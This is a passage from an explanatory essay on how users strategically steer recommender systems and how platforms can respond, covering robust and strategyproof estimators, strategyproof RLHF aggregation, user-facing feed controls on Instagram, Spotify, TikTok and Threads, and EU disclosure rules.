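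In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Only some participants saw how the rule worked. Revealing the rule made standard rules perform 23% worse (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and robust ones 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2). The robust rules reduced the loss in performance from revealing the rule by 59%, although the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 96%. They were also more accurate on average than standard rules when people were trying to game them.

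The experiment is good evidence that researchers can measure manipulation and allow for it, but weaker evidence that the resulting rules are useful for predicting income. In the 2020 version, phone behaviour explained only about 2% of the differences in income between participants, even without gaming.

A recommender could similarly estimate how hard each signal is to manipulate by telling random groups of users that different signals count, much as Cen and colleagues did in their music-player experiment. Button use changed more clearly there than listening time, so the Kenyan method would treat likes as easier to manipulate and give them less weight. But a listener who presses like more often may be giving the service better information, unlike a Kenyan who sends 25 pointless texts to look like someone else.

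### Weighting likes, clicks and other signals

Feeds combine many signals, so designers must also decide how much each should count. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, compare signals on three properties:

- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more likely a user is to produce the signal for an item she values more.
- **Noise** is how much the system's predictions of the signal vary with the data it happens to have.
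- **Strategy-robustness** is how hard the signal is to manipulate.

YouTube gave more weight to likes and dislikes, and less to views, to discourage misleading video titles. Netflix moved in the other direction, from ratings to viewing, because it had much more data on what people watched than on how they rated it.

In the paper's model, two producers compete to appear first in one user's feed. If neither manipulates the signals, the best weight for each signal is proportional to its value-faithfulness divided by the variance of its noise. For example, likes might have a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and a noise variance of 3, while clicks have 0.2 and 0.5. The ratio is then 0.2 for likes and 0.4 for clicks, so clicks should count twice as much even though they are a third as faithful.

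The weights that are best for the user stay the same when producers manipulate the signals, because both producers put in equal effort and the ranking doesn't change. That effort is still wasted, so a platform that cares about producers should favour signals that are hard to manipulate.

Milli and colleagues tested their formula for users using data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They used reactions from one month of 2017 to set the weights for ranking the next month's popular links. These weights delivered more user value than weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's own weights, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes. The top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better sources.

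The value result depends on the assumption that a "love" reaction shows that a person values a link, and that other reactions show value to the extent that they tend to accompany "love". The results for misinformation and source quality are more convincing because they come from separate measures. The test didn't include manipulation, so it can't show whether the weights would still work once producers adapted to them.

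The cancellation argument doesn't apply to users who steer their own feeds, because nobody is pushing in the opposite direction. Tapping "Not interested" takes almost no effort, which makes it easy to fake but also a convenient way to tell the system something true. A rule that gave less weight to every low-effort signal would weaken the control that worked best in the audits of TikTok and YouTube.

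### Users who want to be understood

These methods assume that people want a higher score, which is the main objection to applying them to recommenders. Parents want their children admitted whether or not the family owns many books, and borrowers want larger loans whether or not they can repay them. But a listener who dislikes jazz gains nothing from a high score for jazz. Most people who steer a recommender want it to predict their preferences more accurately.

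Frankel and Kartik warn that their model's result can flip if the designer also wants to know people's gaming ability. A music service might want to know this, because the people who push hardest for jazz may be the ones who most want to hear it next week. Suppose the service should predict *θ + γ* instead of *θ*, and everything else stays the same. Fully trusting the signal now gives an error of 0, since the signal is exactly what the service needs. The weight of 0.59, which was the best choice before, gives an error of 0.59.

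In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) extend strategic classification to users who may want something other than a positive decision. They pay particular attention to the case in which users and the system both want the decision to be correct.

A small invented example shows the effect. A service plays ten jazz songs to each of six new listeners and gives a jazz feed to anyone who finishes enough of them. The three who want a jazz feed would naturally finish 3, 5 and 8 songs, and the three who don't would finish 2, 4 and 6. Each is willing to finish up to two songs more or fewer than she naturally would. The table shows how many listeners get the right feed.

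| What listeners do | Jazz feed for 5 or more songs | Jazz feed for 7 or more songs |
|---|---|---|
| React naturally | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| All try to get the jazz feed | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Each tries to get the feed she wants | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

When listeners want a feed that matches their taste, their steering corrects every mistake the service would have made by requiring five finished songs. A jazz fan who would have finished three songs finishes five, and a listener who doesn't want jazz but would have finished six stops at four. If the service expects gaming and raises the requirement to seven, as the school did with books, the jazz fan can no longer meet it.

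Levanon and Rosenfeld also found that a common training method, designed to keep a wide margin between the two groups, works poorly when users act strategically. In the example, people close to the boundary can move to the correct side themselves, so the service doesn't need to keep them far from it. They propose a training method that accounts for such moves.

But users and platforms don't always want the same thing, as in Shirali's example of music at work. Some people hide embarrassing interests, and others boost videos for strangers. A platform that assumes every signal is meant to help it understand the user will misread these people, and one that expects manipulation will misread cooperative users.

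### Reading actions as teaching

If users are trying to be understood, a system can treat their actions as attempts to teach it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what someone wants from what they do. It usually makes an assumption related to exogeneity, that the person acts as if nobody were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption. It models a person and a robot who share the same payoff, which only the person knows, and shows that the person may do better by choosing an informative action than by choosing the one she would prefer if the robot were not learning from her.

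The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated was trying to teach the system. A system designed to expect teaching could infer which tastes would lead someone to send that signal, instead of concluding that they liked the song.

The system may mistake ordinary behavior for deliberate teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this danger. A literal person acts as she would anyway, while a pedagogic person chooses actions to inform the robot. The robot can likewise interpret actions literally or as teaching, but it may be unclear which kind of person it is dealing with.

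As another example, suppose half of a service's listeners want only jazz and half want both jazz and blues. Each listener hears one song of each kind and likes one of them. Jazz-only listeners always like the jazz song. Listeners who want both are equally likely to like either song if they react naturally, but if they are trying to teach the system, they like the blues song because only someone with their tastes would.

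The service then plays either all jazz or a mixture. All jazz is worth 1 to jazz-only listeners and 0 to the others, while a mixture is worth 0.6 to jazz-only listeners and 1 to the others. After a like for the jazz song, a literal service calculates a two-thirds probability that the listener wants only jazz, so it plays a mixture, which has the higher expected value. A service that expects teaching calculates a probability of 1 and plays only jazz. The table shows the average value to listeners.

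| | Service reads likes literally | Service reads likes as teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Listeners react naturally | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Listeners teach | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Milli and Dragan prove that whenever the two sides share the same payoff, reading a teacher literally works at least as well as reading a literal person as a teacher. The proof has two steps:

1. A literal reading is the best response to a literal person, so switching to a teaching interpretation can't help with her.
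2. A pedagogic person chooses her actions to suit a literal reader, so she does at least as well with that reader as a literal person would.

"Literal or Pedagogic Human?" concludes that a literal reading of people's behavior is safer when the system is unsure whether they are trying to teach it. Experiments with human data supported this, and showed that the teaching interpretation is sensitive to wrong assumptions about how people teach. Such errors are likely on a real feed, where users act on folk theories of how the system works.

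The literal reading is safer, but in the example the teaching interpretation does better on average once more than a fifth of listeners teach. Surveys suggest that more than a fifth of people have steered at some point, but nobody knows what share of their likes and skips were meant to teach the system. A service could use the literal reading for most behaviour and the teaching interpretation where it has evidence of intent, such as a burst of searches on a new subject, though it would need to test whether that evidence is reliable.

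Recent theory suggests that a system can also learn from imperfect choices. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that suggests actions, such as routes to drivers, and observes only whether people follow them. If people always choose their best option, many different sets of preferences fit the data. If they sometimes choose any option that is at least as good as the suggestion, the platform can work out their preferences up to a change of scale. This result concerns people whose choices affect each other, so it doesn't apply directly to one person with a feed.

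Few of these methods have been tested on recommender data. The Goodreads study by Fedorova and colleagues comes closest among recent work, although it tested a strategy for users, not a correction for the platform. Its recommender treated every added book as a genuine preference, including those the simulated campaign had added deliberately, which is why it found the little-read books for the readers who wanted them. A model trained to discount suspicious additions could have lost much of that benefit.

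Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge that a system in which untruthful ratings beat truthful ones looks badly designed from the usual viewpoint of mechanism design. But they argue that the platform may have no reason to replace it, since the campaign can also benefit the platform. A platform that discounted the campaign's additions would also discount the same additions from an author's paid helpers, and vice versa, because the two would look identical in the training data.

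## Estimators and policies that make honest behaviour pay

A service can choose a rule that leaves people nothing to gain by gaming it, instead of predicting how they will game a rule or underweighting the signals they manipulate. A rule is incentive compatible if no one can get a better result by misreporting. Under the strictest version, strategyproofness, honesty is each person's best choice whatever everyone else reports.

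### The mean and the median

Suppose five people in an office share a music player and have to agree on how adventurous it should be, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, and each wants the shared setting as close to their own ideal as possible.

If the player uses the mean of their reports, honest reports produce a setting of 5.4. The person who prefers 8 can report 10 instead, which raises the setting to 5.8, closer to what she wants. If the player uses the median, the setting stays at 5 when she reports 10, because her honest report was already above the median. She can change the median only by reporting less than 5, which would move the setting further from what she wants.

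If all five people misreport to shift the mean, their reports end up at 1, 1, 3, 10 and 10. The setting is then 5, the same as the median of the honest reports. The person in the middle gets the setting she wants, and the other four can't exaggerate any further. But the player now has a misleading record of each person's preference.

The median is slightly less accurate than the mean. The squared distances between the five ideals and the setting add up to 37.2 for the mean and 38 for the median, a difference of 2%. In the worst case, when slightly more than half of the people want one setting and the rest want another, the median's total is about twice the mean's.

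Strategyproofness alone is easy to achieve, since a player that always chose 7 would have it. Getting both honest reports and an accurate result is harder.

### Strategyproof regression

Most services give each person a different prediction but calculate them all with one formula. In the standard version of this problem, everyone's characteristics are public and each person reports one private number. The service fits a formula that predicts the number from the characteristics, and each person wants her prediction to be close to her true number. People can manipulate the usual method, least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, just as they can manipulate the mean.

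Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) showed that minimizing the sum of absolute errors is strategyproof if the service breaks ties in a fixed way. Even a group of people who coordinate their reports can't make one member better off without making another worse off. Their real-world example, which Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018) recount in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, is the fashion chain Zara. Zara predicted demand partly from the quantities store managers requested, and many managers inflated their requests for scarce items. If the fit minimizes absolute errors, raising a request that is already above the fitted line doesn't move the line.

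Chen and colleagues proved that the method stays strategyproof if the service gives people different weights or penalizes complicated formulas, as long as it sets the weights and the penalty without looking at the reports. They also found another family of strategyproof rules. In the simplest case, the service divides people into two groups by a public characteristic such as age, then draws the line that makes the median error zero in both groups. Small departures from these rules, such as fitting a line to the 40th percentile instead of the median, can make manipulation possible again.

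*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) settled how much accuracy the best strategyproof rule can lose in the worst case. For a formula with *d* adjustable coefficients, its squared error can be up to *d* + 1 times that of least squares. That is twice the error for a single shared setting, three times for a line with a slope and an intercept, and 51 times for a formula with 50 coefficients. These are worst-case bounds, and the office example shows that the actual loss can be tiny.

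A lottery can improve the guarantee. In the office, the player could use the mean half the time and otherwise copy the report of one person chosen at random. If the person at 8 reports 10, she has a 50% chance of a setting that is 0.4 closer to her ideal, an average gain of 0.2. But there is also a 10% chance that the player copies her report and overshoots her ideal by 2, so she loses 0.2 on average and gains nothing overall. The lottery lowers the worst-case ratio from 2 to 1.5.

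However, the lottery works only if people care about the plain distance from their ideal. If they care about squared distance, so that a miss of 2 is four times as bad as a miss of 1, they can again gain by exaggerating. Huang and colleagues prove that no lottery can beat *d* + 1 for such people.

These results also assume that each person supplies one number, but a feed user supplies thousands of clicks. Dekel and colleagues showed that minimizing absolute errors is no longer strategyproof when one person controls several data points. Suppose a service scores a band by the median of its songs' ratings, which minimizes the total absolute error. Ana's honest ratings of three songs are 2, 2 and 8, and Ben rates two others at 8. The median is 8, which differs from Ana's ratings by a total of 12. If she lowers her 8 to a 2, the median becomes 2 and differs from her true ratings by only 6.

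### Lying to a model that wants to help

A person can also gain by misreporting to a model that is trained entirely on other people and designed to predict what that person wants. Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), in *The Model Selection Curse*, trace this to model selection, the step in which a statistical method selects which characteristics to use. Methods with many possible characteristics and little data usually need this step to avoid treating noise as a real pattern.

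A small example based on their formulas shows the problem. A music service can tell from a cookie whether a listener has visited a jazz website. Visitors want 11 jazz songs a week and everyone else wants 10, but the service doesn't know this. It has only measured what one earlier visitor and one earlier non-visitor wanted. Each measurement is either 1 song too low (with probability 3/4) or 3 too high (with probability 1/4), so it is right on average. The service uses the cookie only if the two measurements differ by at least 4 songs. Otherwise, it gives everyone the average of the two.

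| Measured for non-visitor | Measured for visitor | Probability | Songs for visitors | Songs for non-visitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 9/16 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 13 | 10 | 3/16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 13 | 14 | 1/16 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 9 | 14 | 3/16 | 14 | 9 |

A new listener who has visited the jazz site wants 11 songs. Her cookie matters only in the last row, where keeping it gives her 3 songs too many and deleting it gives her 2 too few. Deleting it never hurts her and sometimes helps, even though the service is trying to give her exactly what she wants.

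The service uses the cookie only when noise has made the difference between the groups look large, so it overreacts to a user's honest report whenever that report affects its decision. Eliaz and Spiegler call this the model selection curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

The curse arises only with both selection and noise. If the service always used the cookie, her average squared error would be lower with honesty (3) than without the cookie (4). Honesty is also best if the noise is symmetric. But skewed noise is plausible in a feed, because a video left running can inflate someone's watch time by hours, and watch time can't fall below zero.

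More data don't necessarily remove the incentive to delete the cookie. In this example, if the threshold stayed at 4 songs, deleting it would still be the better choice with an unlimited sample, although the choice would almost never matter because the measured difference would almost never reach 4. In practice, statisticians lower the threshold as their samples grow, and Eliaz and Spiegler left open whether that removes the problem. Eliaz and Spiegler (2022) later extended the analysis to several characteristics and again traced the incentive problems to selecting characteristics and shrinking their estimated effects.

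*Should Humans Lie to Machines?* (Caner and Eliaz, 2024) gives conditions under which users have no reason to lie to the lasso in large samples. The lasso is a popular method that penalizes large coefficients and drops characteristics that predict little. Their earlier working paper, *Non-Manipulable Machine Learning*, explains that the penalty must stay above a threshold as the sample grows. If it falls too low, the model fits noise, which gives users their main reason to lie. The usual way of tuning the lasso keeps the penalty small so that the estimates approach the true values, and this can give them that reason.

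However, a heavier penalty isn't always safer. In Eliaz and Spiegler's model with one characteristic and a large sample, a higher fixed penalty for using the characteristic widens the range of cases in which users benefit from lying.

Few listeners could work any of this out. Eliaz and Spiegler reply that a user can delete a cookie and see whether her recommendations improve over time, and that companies could sell advice on what to hide, much as they sell search-engine optimization.

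### When many people train one language model

The office problem also arises on a larger scale when many people's ratings train a single language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that raters who understand how developers combine their choices can have reason to misreport their preferences.

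*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters and a model that can adopt one of two styles. One rater could, for instance, care only about brevity and the other only about accuracy.

| | Brevity | Accuracy | Total if both are honest | Total if the first rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced style | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
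| Terse style | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the developers choose the balanced style. But if the first rater pretends to dislike accuracy as much as she likes brevity, the terse style appears better. Her benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. With more raters, in the worst case, one rater who exaggerates about a quality nobody cares about can wipe out nearly all the benefit to the group.

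Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, a method that prevents this completely (a strategyproof method) can guarantee at most 1/*k* of the best achievable total, however much data it has. For 100 raters, that is 1%. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must in effect either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. Both can turn out very badly for everyone else.

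The median escaped this result in the office because the settings lay on a line and everyone preferred settings closer to their own ideal. Kleine Buening and colleagues also restrict the problem, by assuming that the model can adjust each quality independently of the others. Their method then has three steps:

1. Estimate how much each rater values each quality, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median value for each quality across raters.
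3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins.

Someone who wants shorter answers gains nothing by exaggerating that preference, because the median rater still decides whether the model should be briefer. She also has no reason to pretend to dislike accuracy, assuming that more accurate answers don't have to be longer. That is a strong assumption, because real answers often have to trade accuracy against brevity.

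The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates let raters gain a little by misreporting. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves the limit on that gain. Adding raters brings the median closer to the group's average but also increases the effect of estimation errors. With four times as many raters, each must make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the guaranteed limit on those errors the same.

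The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 51 raters slightly prefer jokes and 49 hate them, the model tells jokes. The method is guaranteed to approach the best model for the group only if the median rater is close to the average one, an assumption that fails when a minority has much more at stake.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers two other rules: voting separately on each issue, and following one person chosen at random. Some proposals pay raters to reward honesty, but *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that most of these cover feedback collected only once. People who give feedback repeatedly, as feed users do every day, have more opportunity to manipulate it.

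### Trustworthy algorithms

Cen and colleagues (2023) propose a standard for recommenders that covers both honesty and feed quality. An algorithm is κ-trustworthy if it gives the user no incentive to strategize and guarantees her an average payoff of at least κ.

Mia, the horror fan in the film service example, shows why the standard has two parts. She gets 0.30 per recommendation by clicking honestly and 0.50 by hiding her taste for one comedy, so the service isn't trustworthy for any κ. If it ignored her clicks and picked at random from all 20 films, she would have no reason to steer. She enjoys six of them, so she would get 0.30, and the service would be trustworthy for any κ up to 0.30. To reach a higher κ, the service has to use her clicks without penalizing her for honest ones.

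Cen and colleagues doubt that a platform can instead clean up strategic data afterwards, because people strategize for so many different reasons. They suggest two ways to make an algorithm more trustworthy:

- **A choice of algorithms.** If Mia could pick a horror feed from a menu, she could click on the comedy without losing the feed. Her choice would also show the platform what she thought was wrong with the default.
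- **Feedback channels.** If Mia could tell the platform directly that she wants mostly horror, her clicks wouldn't have to carry that message.

Both work by giving people another way to express what they want, so their ordinary clicks can be sincere. People may still use the new channel strategically. Haupt and colleagues argue that platforms can take explicit feedback at face value, because giving it doesn't require people to pass up anything they enjoy. The music-player experiment casts doubt on this, since a few words about the algorithm changed how many songs people rated.

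### Three changes to a recommender

In Haupt and colleagues' model, minority users avoid mainstream items they like so that the platform won't mistake them for majority users. The paper proposes three remedies.

**Over-representing the minority.** The platform acts as if the minority were larger than it is, for example by copying its members' records in the training data. Unclear records then lead to a minority feed more often, so minority users can behave more honestly and still get that feed. However, more majority users get the wrong feed, and users as a whole may end up worse off. The remedy may also come too late. In the example with three types of content, the whole minority already avoids mainstream items. Counting its members twice would change nothing, because the platform would still have no record of a minority user clicking on one.

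The platform commits to ignoring clicks on mainstream items, as an automatic private mode would. Minority users can then enjoy these items, which raises their payoff during the cold start from 0.30 to 0.60.

Haupt and colleagues warn that the platform loses evidence and may make worse recommendations later. With the earlier numbers, the platform would lose nothing, because honest users in both groups click on mainstream items equally often. The promise would therefore restore the honest outcome, which is better for both groups. If one group liked mainstream items more than the other, ignoring those clicks would discard useful information.

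Their general argument that such promises can't make things worse is less convincing. It relies on the claim that taking options away from one player never creates a new equilibrium, which is false in general because the platform might give up the option that would have led it away from a bad outcome.

**Improving the cold start.** The platform chooses more carefully which items to show a new user first. Ideally, people enjoy these items and reveal their tastes by how they react, but the two aims usually conflict. In the example, 90% of mainstream items appeal to everyone, so reactions to them don't show which group a user belongs to. Minority items separate the groups well but bore the majority.

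How much a platform should sacrifice to learn about people depends on how much personalization can add, which in this example is very little. If the platform showed everyone only mainstream items, each user would get 0.9 in the cold start and 1.8 afterwards, for a total of 2.70. That is more than either group gets under the honest outcome. People whose tastes overlap less would lose much more from such a feed.

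### What researchers have tested on people

Almost all of this work consists of theorems. The exception is strategyproof regression, which Perote, Perote-Peña and Vorsatz (2015) tested in a laboratory. According to Huang and colleagues, participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof rule that fits a line using medians. This result is encouraging, but a lab task with a known rule is very different from a recommendation feed.

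Caner and Eliaz tested their advice on the lasso in simulations. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved their results but did not run a trial with human raters. Nobody appears to have measured whether a κ-trustworthy recommender changes how people behave. Haupt and colleagues surveyed TikTok users about their existing habits and a hypothetical private mode, but not about the three remedies.

The theorems also assume that people know when honesty is their best choice. Real users act on folk theories, and someone who believes that one click will transform her feed will keep avoiding such clicks even if the platform ignores them. A promise to ignore some clicks helps only if people hear about it and believe it. Researchers could test this with a music player like the one Cen and colleagues built, by telling a random half of the participants that listening to chart hits won't affect their recommendations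 and checking whether that half skips fewer hits than the other.

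## Controls that let people state what they want

Ana skipped a song she enjoyed because skipping was her only way to ask for less music like it. If she could write the request instead, she could play the song to the end, and her listening history would show that she liked it. Cen and colleagues recommend feedback channels for this reason, and several large platforms have added them since 2025.

The argument works only if the system gives the request more weight than the click. In the cat-video example, a user got 0.5 from watching a cat video and 0.8 from watching anything else, and believed that one view would fill her feed with cats. Suppose she can now ask for fewer cat videos, so that one view fills only a tenth of her later feed with them. Watching gives her 0.5 now but reduces what she gets from each later video by an average of 0.03. She should watch if she expects to see at most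 16 more videos, but still skip if she expects to see more. On a real feed the effect of one view would probably fade, which gives her less reason to skip. Even so, a control that only weakens the effect of clicks can leave heavy users with a reason to limit their clicks.

### What the platforms offer

Instagram announced an editable list of interests for Reels, its short-video section, in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), and extended the list to its main feed in June 2026. Facebook began taking requests in plain language in October, according to Hutchinson's *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (2026). On Threads, Meta's text-based network, people had been jokingly addressing posts to the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature*. Such posts now change the feed, as described in Meta's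 *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026).

YouTube is testing a separate feed that people create with a written prompt, so far only in English in the United States. TikTok has introduced adjustable topics (*More ways to discover new content and creators you love*, 2025) and also lets people reset their recommendations (Axios, *Clean your feed*). Spotify lets Premium subscribers in the US and New Zealand tell its algorithm what they want in written notes (Hypebot, *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want*, 2026). Listeners can also make some of their listening count for less (Spotify, *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*).

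| Control | What the person does | What changes | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, Your Algorithm | Adds topics or asks for more or less of them | Recommendations across the app | No time limit given |
| Facebook, Your Algorithm | Adds or removes topics, or types a request | Main feed and Reels | Starts immediately |
| Threads, Dear Algo | Writes a request in a public post, or reposts someone else's | The person's feed | Lasts three days |
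| YouTube, custom feed | Writes a prompt | A separate feed on the Home tab | Expires after 30 days without use |
| TikTok, Manage Topics | Sets how often broad topics such as sports or travel appear | Their frequency, though none disappears entirely | No time limit given |
| TikTok, feed refresh | Picks the reset option in the settings | What the app has learned about the person | Learning then starts again |
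| Spotify, Taste Profile notes | Reads a summary of their tastes and writes a correction | The Home page | Usually starts within hours |
| Spotify, exclusions | Excludes a playlist or track | Past and future plays count for less | Starts within 48 hours and lasts until reversed |

A request that lasts three days suits someone who wants more posts about a basketball game, but anyone avoiding posts about betting would have to repeat it about 120 times a year. The effect of a reset can also fade quickly, since new accounts in the TikTok audit were seeing a topic in nearly half their videos soon after they started watching videos about it.

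People also want to control more than topics. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, notes that Instagram's tool doesn't let people ask for more posts from accounts they follow. On Facebook, a tap on "Not interested" doesn't show whether the person objects to the subject, the author or that particular post, so Facebook may now ask a follow-up question about what they disliked and let them answer in their own words.

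Instagram also labels posts it recommends because of the list, for example with "From Running". These labels give people some evidence that a request worked, which they rarely get after a skip or a like.

Videos that people watch in YouTube's custom feed go into their ordinary watch history and may influence their main recommendations. So someone who creates a custom feed for celebrity gossip to keep it out of her main feed would still have to be careful about what she watches.

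### Taking plays out of the record

Spotify's exclusions come closer to letting people behave naturally, because they change how a play counts toward a person's taste profile. In Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023), an engineer who worked on the feature explains that the company's systems had treated everything a person streamed as evidence of taste. More than 30% of the engineer's own listening was music for sleeping, so Discover Weekly, a playlist meant to introduce new music, kept filling with soft piano. Other people played songs for their children or shared an account.

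The team made three decisions about what the button should do:

- It covers past plays as well as future ones. Otherwise, someone who had played white noise every night for a year might have waited months for a noticeable change.
- It covers plays from the excluded playlist, but the same songs still count when the person plays them from somewhere else.
- It doesn't extend to similar music, because the team didn't want to guess what else the person would exclude.

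Because exclusions also cover past plays, listeners can play a song now and exclude it later. But each exclusion has a narrow scope, so parents may have dozens of playlists to exclude. In September 2026 Spotify added a single switch that keeps children's and family music out of recommendations. Christoffel (2026), in *Spotify’s newest feature has been on my Apple Music wishlist for years*, welcomed the switch as a parent whose toddler's songs had taken over his own Apple Music recommendations.

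By contrast, TikTok's keyword filters use AI to also block synonyms of the words a person enters. This catches more unwanted videos but may also remove some the person would have liked. TikTok shows people which extra words it is filtering, so they can at least spot any that don't fit.

By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used Spotify's playlist exclusions. They were playing about 4% more recommended music than before, and nearly 10% more music overall. These changes are large for Spotify, where most new features change such figures by a fraction of a percent. But people chose whether to use the feature, and those who did may already have been becoming keener listeners.

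If both figures compare people with their own earlier listening, more than half of the extra listening must have come from music that wasn't recommended, because a 4% rise in recommended music can add at most 4% to the total. People may have played more sleep music once it no longer spoiled their recommendations, as the design argument predicts, or they may have been listening more for unrelated reasons.

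Before the launch, Spotify also ran an A/B test that showed a message about the feature to people who opened any of about 100 playlists, such as Deep Sleep. About 12% tapped the button in the message to open the menu. Spotify reports that users of the feature then played more recommended music. Comparing everyone who was offered the button with everyone who wasn't would be more convincing, because the result wouldn't depend on who chose to press it.

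### Feeds steered by written requests

Large language models can interpret requests that don't fit a list of topics, such as "calm posts about politics", but running one on every post for every user would be slow and expensive. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) therefore trains a smaller model to imitate a language model's judgments of whether a user would like an item, given what they asked for. The smaller model is fast enough to respond to requests in real time.

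A service could add such a judgment to a weighted sum like the one X uses. Suppose one post scores 0.9 based on a person's past behaviour and has a 10% chance of fitting her request, while another scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance. If the request has a weight of 0.2, the first post ranks higher, with a total of 0.92 against 0.68. If the weight is 1, the second ranks higher, with 1.4 against 1.0. Her request is the same in both cases and she can't see the weight, so she may need folk theories about the request box, just as she did about likes.

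*PILOT* (2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The model turns a request into proposed rules, which take effect only if the user accepts them, and it never scores or ranks posts itself. Users can pause, edit or delete each rule, or restore an earlier version of the whole list. The study compares three sets of controls on the same ranking system, so that differences between the sets come from what people can express and inspect. The fullest set has written requests, filters for keywords and authors, and an option to match posts by their inferred topic.

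*PILOT*'s approach lets people check how the system interpreted their request. *CTRL-Rec*'s approach can handle qualities that are hard to write as rules, but users have to judge from the resulting feed whether the model interpreted their request correctly.

People may also leave things out of their requests. Someone who asks for "no politics" may not have considered whether she wants news about a strike at her children's school. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* with an interview that helps people find such gaps before the system builds the feed. In an online study with custom feeds on the social network Bluesky, participants significantly preferred feeds based on these interviews to feeds based on descriptions they wrote without help.

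This is good evidence that a blank text box is not the best way to find out what people want. Both feeds were built from stated preferences, so the comparison doesn't show whether either would beat a feed trained on clicks. It also doesn't show whether people with a better feed stop steering by other means.

### Editing a chatbot's memory

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can keep notes about a user and use them in later conversations. The user can read the notes, correct or delete them, or ask the chatbot to remember something new. The software adds relevant notes to the language model's input, so an edit can affect the next answer without retraining.

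A chatbot's memory is easier to steer than a feed's taste profile because users can read and delete its notes, while the profile is usually a list of numbers. If a vegetarian plans a steak dinner for a friend and the chatbot notes that she likes steak, she can delete the note. On a video app, she might have to skip steak recipes for days without knowing what the app had inferred.

But people can write notes that are useful and untrue. Someone with no medical training might tell a chatbot that she is a nurse because she wants more technical answers. Like the thumbs-up for the hated Blink-182 song, the note is wrong about her but may get her what she wants. It could also do harm if the chatbot leaves out a warning that a nurse wouldn't need. Such notes would also mislead a company that used them to learn how nurses use its product.

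### Why people may go on steering with clicks

Many people never use controls. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues found that explicit feedback takes effort and over-represents people who like to express themselves. It also found that people are more willing to give feedback about entertainment than in complex tasks, which is encouraging for feeds. Social Media Today predicted, without offering data, that few people would use Instagram's topic controls because most just want to start scrolling.

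The 20 million people who used Spotify's exclusions were about 3.5% of the 574 million monthly users the company reported for the third quarter of 2023. The low share doesn't necessarily mean the feature failed, since many listeners have no sleep playlist to exclude. Use also depends on how easy a control is to find. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan complained that people had to tap "share" on TikTok to find the "Not interested" option, and Liu and colleagues found that many people didn't know YouTube had one.

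People may also ask for things they don't enjoy. If someone requests fewer gossip videos and then watches every one that appears, the service has to choose between following the request and following the viewing. Narayanan argues that an app that follows automatic reactions and ignores explicit requests "feeds your basest impulses." Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a divided user supports his argument, because it treats the wishes of the user's forward-looking side as the real ones. But sometimes the request is a mistake, as with the people in Li and colleagues' study who turned personalization off and then back on.

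A company that judges controls by viewing time will tend to favor what people click over what they request. If a request helps someone stop watching gossip and go to bed, viewing time falls and the control looks like a failure. Spotify's evidence has the same limitation, because people can play more music without being more satisfied. Asking people a week later whether they still want what they requested would be a better test.

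People can also game these controls by exaggerating their requests. Spotify's notes can't enforce "always show" or "never show", and TikTok's topic settings only change how often a topic appears. If a service only partly follows requests, someone who wants a little less football has a reason to ask for none, much as the person in the office asked for 10 when she wanted 8.

Dear Algo requests are public posts, so people who avoid embarrassing videos on TikTok are unlikely to ask for them on Threads. They may instead ask for subjects that make them look good. Anyone can repost a request to apply it to their own feed, so fans or activists could spread one that favours their cause. Spotify's notes seem less exposed to such campaigns, since Spotify hasn't described any way for artists to target the notes or see which request led a listener to their music.

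### What platforms have to disclose

Article 27 of the European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small companies, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The explanation must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options people have to change the parameters. If a platform offers several ways to order what people see, it must let them switch easily where the ranking appears.

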